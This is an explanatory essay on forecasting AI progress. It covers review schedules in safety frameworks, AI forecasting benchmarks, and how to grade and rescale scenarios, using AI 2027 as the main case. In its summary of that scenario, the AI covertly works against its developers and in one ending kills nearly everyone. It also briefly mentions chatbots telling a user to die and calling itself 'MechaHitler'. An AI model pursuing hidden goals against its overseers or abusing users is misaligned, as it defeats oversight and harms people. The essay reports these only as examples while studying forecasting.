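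AI developers use both scheduled dates and triggers to decide when to review. Under its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test models for dangerous abilities after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model). If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, as Astral Codex Ten reported, a sixfold increase takes about nine months, so the three-month rule would usually prompt a test first.

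Anthropic publishes system cards when it releases models, and separate risk reports on a schedule. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* cites risk reports from February and August 2026, and system cards for two models in April. Six months is the longest interval that Anthropic's policy allowed when it introduced these reports in February, so the company only just kept to its schedule. The public version of the August report is redacted, which limits how far outsiders can compare it with the February one.

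The European Union goes furthest in asking for forecasts. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, developers of the most capable models define tiers of risk and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys and combined forecasts, but they must explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

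The Code also requires companies to assess their safety framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reason to think it is no longer adequate. Each revision needs a version number, a date and a note of what changed and why, which covers most of the record recommended above. Companies also have to update a separate risk report on their most capable models for the EU's AI Office at least every six months, with some exceptions.

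These rules are sensible but have weaknesses as a source of forecasts. Each company defines its own tiers, so two companies' dates may refer to quite different abilities. Companies send the full documents to the AI Office but need to publish only summaries, and only where this helps reduce risk, so outside forecasters may never see estimates they could score. The AI Office could fix much of this by publishing old estimates once their dates have passed. Twelve months is also a long time between reviews for abilities that grow about sevenfold in that period.

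### AI systems that can forecast every week

Long intervals between reviews are mainly due to human panels being slow and expensive. AI forecasting systems could remove both limits. A forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen estimates in his newsletter, Telling the Future (2026), that a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from PDF files. The forecaster has changed his mind since 2025, when he wrote that the best models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions.

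The best public test of AI forecasting is ForecastBench. It uses a regularly updated set of 1,000 questions about events that haven't happened when a system answers, so no system can have seen the answers in training (*ForecastBench*, 2024). In 2024, expert forecasters beat the best language model. By July 2026, some systems had matched superforecasters, and the Forecasting Research Institute ranked one from Cassi AI first among them. That system splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. If it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the superforecasters about 41% of the time.

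The trend towards parity was itself a good short-run forecast. In Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, an extrapolation had put parity at June 2026 for questions built from published data series and at August 2026 for questions taken from prediction markets. AI systems got there in May and July. (The same extrapolation gave November 2026 for all questions together, later than either part, which is odd.)

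AI systems have done less well in other tests. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) cites Metaculus results in which AI systems were approaching the site's crowd forecast in May 2026 but were still far behind its professional forecasters. They seem to have done better in a newer contest on the site. *Telling the Future* reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer tournament while it was still running, but warns that such contests are closer to exhibition matches than to strict comparisons.

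The bigger problem for long-run forecasting is that nearly all this evidence covers a few weeks or months. A system joins ForecastBench's preliminary ranking once at least 225 of its data questions have resolved, usually about ten days after it submits its forecasts, and the main ranking after 50 days. Good Judgment makes the same complaint in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026), noting that only a fraction of the questions have resolved and that those lean towards the shortest horizons. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but it is right about this. *Telling the Future* lists a question that Preseen is tracking about whether the Nasdaq share index will fall by at least 65% from its peak before the end of 2030. If the index doesn't fall that far, nobody can score the forecast until then.

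Another limitation of the market questions is that forecasters receive the current market price with each question. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) recalculated the scores as of 11 August. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did worse than the market price, and none reliably beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. A system that mostly copies the price would look skilful on this test but be useless for a question about 2040 that nobody trades on. Relying on prices can also carry a market's overreaction into a forecast. Good Judgment recalls that when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, markets swung towards the view that the US central bank had finished raising interest rates, while superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts and turned out to be right.

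The closest thing to a long-run test is the experiment in which Kauk put the ESPAI extinction question to language models. It can't show accuracy, but it does show how the answers behave when someone asks again:

- **Newer models don't give a different answer.** Release date had no clear effect on the estimate. The models had no web access, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, so asking them every month would probably return mostly old survey results.
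- **A single answer is noisy.** Only 54% of the variation in single answers reflected real differences between models and settings, and the rest was chance. For averages of five answers, the share was 85%.
- **More expensive models give higher estimates.** The typical figure rose from 7.0% for the cheapest models to 13.2% for the most expensive. A team that upgraded its model between two reviews could see its forecast nearly double when nothing had happened.

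The last two problems are easy to handle. A team can average the forecasts from at least five runs. Whenever it changes models, it can run the old and new ones on the same question with the same information, and record any difference between their forecasts as the result of a change in method rather than new evidence.

The team with the method for catching failing training runs could have an AI system forecast its one-year and three-year questions every week. The system can look for signs that a library is adding the method, and the one-year result will show whether its forecasts deserve any weight. A change of, say, ten percentage points that lasts two weeks could prompt the team to review the forecast. For the 2036 question, an AI system can collect new evidence and check that the sources still exist, but the team should make the forecast itself once a year.

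## Comparing a scenario with events and rewriting it

The team with the method for catching failing training runs could write a scenario as well as giving a probability for 2036. A scenario is a detailed story of one way the future could go, with events for 2027, 2028 and each year after. Every year, the team can compare the story with what has happened and work out how far the world is ahead of it or behind it. If the team gives only the probability, it will have nothing to compare with events in 2028.

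### What a story adds to a probability

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project has written two of the best-known AI scenarios, and he sees them as a complement to ordinary forecasts. In an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, he argued that writing out every step can change a forecaster's mind. The forecaster may find that each step toward a seemingly crazy future makes sense, or that a seemingly likely future has a plot hole nobody can fix. A scenario also gives people specific events to disagree about, whereas people arguing about a phrase like "fast takeoff" may be picturing different events.

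A full scenario is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If each year of a five-year scenario has a 50% chance of going roughly as written, given that the earlier years did, the whole scenario has about a 3% chance (0.5⁵).

Choosing the most likely event at every step doesn't produce a realistic story, as Kokotajlo's co-author Eli Lifland explained to Filan (2026) in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. If a shocking event has a 3% chance of happening in any month, a writer who always picks the most likely course will never include it, but the chance that it happens at least once in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or 52%. Lifland thinks his group probably included too few shocks. However, any particular shock is unlikely, so critics can easily attack a scenario that includes one.

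### Several scenarios at once

Planners in business and defence dealt with this problem decades ago by writing several scenarios and not relying on any single one. In the early 1970s, Pierre Wack's team at the oil company Shell wrote a set that included a sharp rise in oil prices forced by the producing countries. When prices jumped in late 1973, Shell's managers had already discussed how they would respond. Shell is often said to have adjusted faster than its rivals because of this, though we can't know how it would have done without the scenarios.

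Wack also separated uncertain events from those already bound to happen. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, towns downstream will flood within days, so every scenario should include the flood.

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed assumption-based planning for the US Army. Planners list the assumptions a plan depends on and pick out those that events could overturn. They choose signposts for these assumptions, which are observable events chosen in advance as signs of which scenario is coming true. They then decide how to try to keep each assumption true and how to prepare in case it fails.

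In its ten-year hopes, the team assumes that researchers will still supervise their own training runs. A good signpost would be a major software library making an AI agent the default supervisor. The team could prepare by writing code that an agent can use.

In 2023 the British Government Office for Science published five scenarios for AI in 2030. They differ in how capable AI becomes, who controls it, how safe it is, how widely people use it and how countries get on with each other. In "AI Disrupts the Workforce", automation causes serious job losses. In "AI Disappoints", capabilities improve only somewhat and investors look elsewhere. Since Todd found that nearly everyone has underestimated recent progress, a planner can more or less rule out the second scenario's account of capabilities.

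A set like this is good for testing whether a policy would work in very different worlds. It's less useful for judging who forecasts well, because five scenarios cover so many possibilities that parts of them are bound to come true.

### A 2021 story about 2026

Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, while he was at a research group called the Center on Long-Term Risk. It is a single story, written one year at a time. He imagined 2022, then wrote 2023 as if his account of 2022 had happened, and continued this way to 2026. He expected real events to diverge from the story quickly.

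| In the story | What happened |
|---|---|
| Models write "notes to self" and work in "bureaucracies" of several components | Companies built reasoning models and teams of AI agents |
| Training the largest models costs hundreds of millions of dollars in 2023 | Training costs passed $100 million that year |
| The US and China are in a full-on battle over chips in 2024 | The US restricted chip exports in 2022 |
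| New factories ease the chip shortage in 2024 | The shortage got worse |
| AI matches human experts at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025 | AI first beat human players in 2022 |
| AI assistants become useful for serious work in 2026 | They did |
| By 2026 the internet has split into four territories with their own censorship and propaganda | It mostly hasn't |

Kokotajlo told Collier that he was probably wrong about propaganda, but he isn't sure, because the people who run bot farms don't publish their results. He also thinks he slightly underestimated how widely people would use chatbots.

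Some of his predictions came true for reasons he hadn't expected. He thought companies would create agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used mathematics, coding and web research problems. A grader who checks only dates would miss this error, and a forecaster who is wrong about the mechanism is more likely to make wrong predictions later.

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), by an outside reader, grades the scenario's claims for 2022 to 2024. Of 35 claims, 19 were right, 9 were partly right or ambiguous and 7 were wrong. These totals come from adding up the post's rows, because its printed totals are slightly off. The share of claims that were fully right fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024. The grader thought claims about technology did better than claims about society, which fits the record of other AI forecasts.

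This grading took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition. The grader also changed several scores after discussing them with Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo. Few people would still be reading the story if it had failed, which is another reason for caution. Kokotajlo challenged future critics to produce a story of their own from 2021 with as much detail and more accuracy. That's a fair challenge, but without rival stories it's hard to say how much of his success was luck.

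### *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to the following years and added numerical forecasts. They wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started over.

In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds AI that speeds up its own research. China's government merges the country's AI projects in mid-2026 and steals OpenBrain's best model in early 2027. AI then automates coding, and superintelligence follows within about a year. When staff notice signs that the AI is working against them, a committee of officials and executives has to choose whether to keep racing or slow down. In the "race" ending, AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, the American AI turns out to share human goals.

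The authors thought the race ending was more likely. Lifland told Filan that they added the other ending partly because a single one might have made them look too confident. They also tried for a while to write a safer slowdown, in which people had more than a few months to make AI safe, but couldn't find a politically realistic way for it to happen. They might never have noticed that difficulty if they had only had to estimate the probability of success.

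Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 when the story came out, but Lifland says that shifting the takeoff to 2028 or 2029 would have been a lot of work.

### Grading a scenario

The AI Futures Project grades *AI 2027* by measuring how fast the world is moving compared with the story. A team can do the same for its own scenario in five steps:

1. Copy out every claim with a date. When the grader of the 2021 story tried using a language model for this, it found two claims that the grader had missed, but it also merged separate claims and invented dates.
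2. Score each number by its relative pace, the progress observed so far divided by the progress the scenario predicted for the same period.
3. Combine the scores, using a rule chosen in advance.
4. Judge the claims without numbers separately, as right, wrong or unclear.
5. Rescale the remaining dates by dividing the months from the start of the scenario by the relative pace.

Suppose the team's scenario starts in January 2027, with the first software library adding its method after eight months and the third after 24. The first library actually adds it in late November, after about 10.7 months. In that time the scenario predicted 10.7 months of progress and the world made eight, so the relative pace is 8/10.7, or 0.75. At that pace, the third library adds the method after 24/0.75 = 32 months, at the end of August 2029 instead of the end of 2028. (One library is very thin evidence for a pace,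 so the team shouldn't rely on this date.)

The answer to step 2 can depend on the scale. If a scenario has revenue growing from $5 billion to $20 billion in a year and actual revenue reaches $10 billion, the relative pace in dollars is 5/15, or 0.33. On a logarithmic scale, which suits anything that grows by a steady percentage, the pace is 0.5 because revenue doubled once instead of twice.

Step 4 needs judgement even when a claim looks clear. In the *AI 2027* scenario, no incident in 2025 is as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. But in July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". A footnote had excluded behaviour that users deliberately provoked, and the authors couldn't say how far users had provoked Grok.

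### The gradings of February and August 2026

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), the first grading, found that progress on the numerical predictions was about 65% as fast as in the story. Most of the other predictions were on schedule. In *AI 2027*, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence fills 2027, roughly months 21 to 33 after publication. Dividing by 0.65 lengthens the takeoff from 12 months to about 18 and moves it to months 32 to 51, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The AI Futures Project then moved the whole period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because it expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly.

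In August the group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* put the pace at 70–90%, with 75% as Kokotajlo's working figure. The two gradings found errors in both directions:

| Prediction in *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion in 2025 | It reached about $20 billion |
| A leading company is worth $500 billion by June 2025 | OpenAI was, in October |
| AI scores 85% on the coding test SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5% |
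| The leading company is 3–9 months ahead of its rivals in late 2025 | The lead was 0–2 months |
| Chinese models are about six months behind in mid-2026 | They were about seven months behind |
| China's government consolidates the country's AI projects in mid-2026 | The authors saw no sign of it |
| The leading company can keep out criminal gangs and disloyal staff by mid-2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI couldn't, in the authors' view |

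The AI Futures Project calls its prediction about public attention to AI its biggest numerical error. The survey it had chosen to track this showed no increase, but the group thinks AI has become much more prominent and wonders whether it picked the wrong measure.

### Problems with a single ratio

The result of grading a scenario depends partly on how the grader averages the scores. In February, the AI Futures Project averaged by subject and estimated that progress was running at 58–66% of the scenario's pace. Averaging the 15 individual predictions would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group preferred to average by subject because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which it considers less informative than what AI can do. That's reasonable, but the choice makes a large difference to the forecast. A milestone that the scenario places at month 24 would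 arrive after 41 months at 58% of the scenario's pace and after 29 months at 84%.

An average also leaves out how the scenario's events depend on one another. China consolidates its AI projects before the theft, and the theft makes the race closer when the committee votes. If the consolidation never happens, the committee may face a different choice, so applying a ratio can't give the right date for the vote.

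Some low scores reflect a starting estimate that was too high more than slow progress. After *AI 2027* was published, a METR trial led the group to lower its estimate of how much AI had been helping researchers in early 2025. By the end of the year, its estimate had risen only to about the level where the scenario began, so the comparison showed almost no progress even though the help from AI had clearly grown.

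Before the August grading, the authors also removed from the list the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the old computing predictions for late 2025. They call these changes minor, but the benchmark prediction was one of the worst misses in February, so removing it may account for some of the rise from 65% to 75%. Grading both the old and new lists would have shown whether it did.

The authors grade their own work, and in some cases use their own estimates as the result. They publish a spreadsheet so that others can check their scores, which are not flattering. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside check from autumn 2025, was more favorable and put the world only about a month behind the scenario. But Naam concludes from OpenAI's and Google's internal figures that the scenario greatly overestimates the length of tasks AI can finish in real research. Self-grading therefore doesn't seem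 to have biased the scores in the authors' favor.

Outsiders can also be stricter about deadlines. *situational awareness a two year scorecard* grades a set of predictions from 2024 and marks claims "Open" or "Pending" until their dates arrive. It also does not count AI revenue as a success, despite good headlines, because revenue is well behind the predicted figure of about $100 billion a year.

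### When the pace changes

Rescaling assumes the future will run at the same relative pace as the past. In August 2026, 16 months after publication, a pace of 0.75 meant the world had reached the story's 12-month point. At that pace, a milestone at month 24 was 16 months away. If the pace then doubled to 1.5, the milestone would be only eight months away and would arrive on its original date.

Lifland and colleagues reported in November that METR had attributed perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI itself. The pace there had about doubled, so AI's share comes to a speed-up of roughly 1.7 times (2^0.8). *AI 2027* has AI providing that much help five months later. AI's contribution to research had been one of the slowest measures in both earlier gradings, but within three months it was ahead of the scenario.

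METR's range for the total speed-up was 1.3 to 3 times. At the low end, AI's share would be about 1.2 times and the lead over the story would probably disappear. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace had barely changed. The acceleration became clear once METR counted models that Anthropic hadn't released. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. A grader outside the company therefore couldn't have made this correction from public events alone.

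### Vivid detail and the likeliest year

People tend to find a detailed story more probable than a vague one, even though every added detail makes it less probable. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations that year. The second event can't be more likely than the first, but the second group's average estimate was 0.47% and the first group's was 0.14%.

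*AI 2027* is open to the same mistake. Lifland recalls putting the chance that AI systems would develop the particular goals in the story at only about 10% or 20%. He also credits much of the story's success to Scott Alexander, who rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. Lifland argues that a story makes the issue feel real to people who would never finish an abstract argument. He is probably right, but a story that feels real can also easily seem more likely than it is.

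Kokotajlo accepts that "a fully fleshed out story is way less likely to be true" and doesn't expect anyone to trust every part of such a story.

Readers also took the 2027 in the title for the authors' median, so in November 2025 the authors added a note to the foreword explaining that it was their mode. Rescaling doesn't fix this, because a rescaled mode still isn't the date by which the event has a 50% chance of happening. Kokotajlo allowed for this to some extent in August. The rescaled story put automated coding in mid-2027, but he moved his own forecast only one month earlier in response.

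### Rescale, rewrite or drop

Rescaling is enough when events are happening in the expected order and for the expected reasons, and the main measures have similar relative paces. As a rule of thumb, the highest relative pace should be no more than about one and a half times the lowest. If the pace has clearly changed, the team should apply the recent pace to the remaining months and also give dates for a slower and a faster pace.

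A scenario needs rewriting when a step that later events depend on has failed, or when its parts have drifted so far apart that one ratio can't describe them. The writer should replace the part that is now in the past with what happened and continue from today. The technical half of *AI 2027* could be rescaled, with some doubt about the November figures, but the Chinese half needs new events. The AI Futures Project has so far left the text unchanged and published a separate scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026, which keeps the original available for grading. A small team can make rewriting easier by keeping its scenario to a page or two and numbering the dates as months from the start.

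Forecasters should drop a scenario when its central assumption has failed or when no remaining event in it would change a decision. If AI agents take over the supervision of training runs, for example, the team can't fix its story about researchers switching on its method by rescaling the timeline. The team should still grade the story and keep the result, because discarding failed scenarios would leave a record of only successes.

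Even a scenario that is holding up well against events shouldn't be the only one. Zvi, who writes the blog TheZvi, worries that people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as a baseline. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than that or has no fallback for a later date. The team could keep a second scenario, in which its method spreads slowly and AI research speeds up much less than expected, and choose a signpost for 2028 that would look different in each.
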